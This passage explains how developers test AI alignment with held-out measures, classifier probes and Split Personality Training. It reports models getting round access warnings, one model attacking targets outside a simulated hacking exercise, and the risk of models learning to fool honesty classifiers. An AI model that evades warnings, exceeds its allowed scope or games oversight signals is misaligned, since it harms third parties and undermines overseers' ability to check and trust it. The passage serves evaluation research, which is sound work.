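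Developers therefore need some *held-out* measures, which they never use for training or for choosing between versions. OpenAI built some of its tests only after GPT-6 Astra had finished training. In one, a model could either stop at a warning, such as a message denying it access, or look for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around in 64 percent of trials and Astra in 19 percent. Astra could not have trained on this test, so its score is better evidence of a general disposition than a score on training tasks would be. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on a test of respecting warnings tended to do better in actual use.

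A model that does well on one held-out test can do badly on another. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut nearby, and Astra never attacked the shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute then ran simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Both tests concern restraint, but candor could be just as uneven. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

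Internal signals are good candidates to be held out of training. Pandey's training rewarded the models' replies without using the classifier, which may be why the classifier kept working. If developers rewarded a model for activations that the classifier labeled honest, the model could learn to change its activations without changing its conduct. Dingeto gave a similar warning about the test for hidden knowledge.

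*Split Personality Training* protects the main model by training an honest reporter in a small add-on set of parameters, which researchers switch off while the main model works. Unlike confession training, this leaves the parameters that produce ordinary answers unchanged. The reporter's honesty therefore can't spread to the main model, whose answers to users are no more candid than before.
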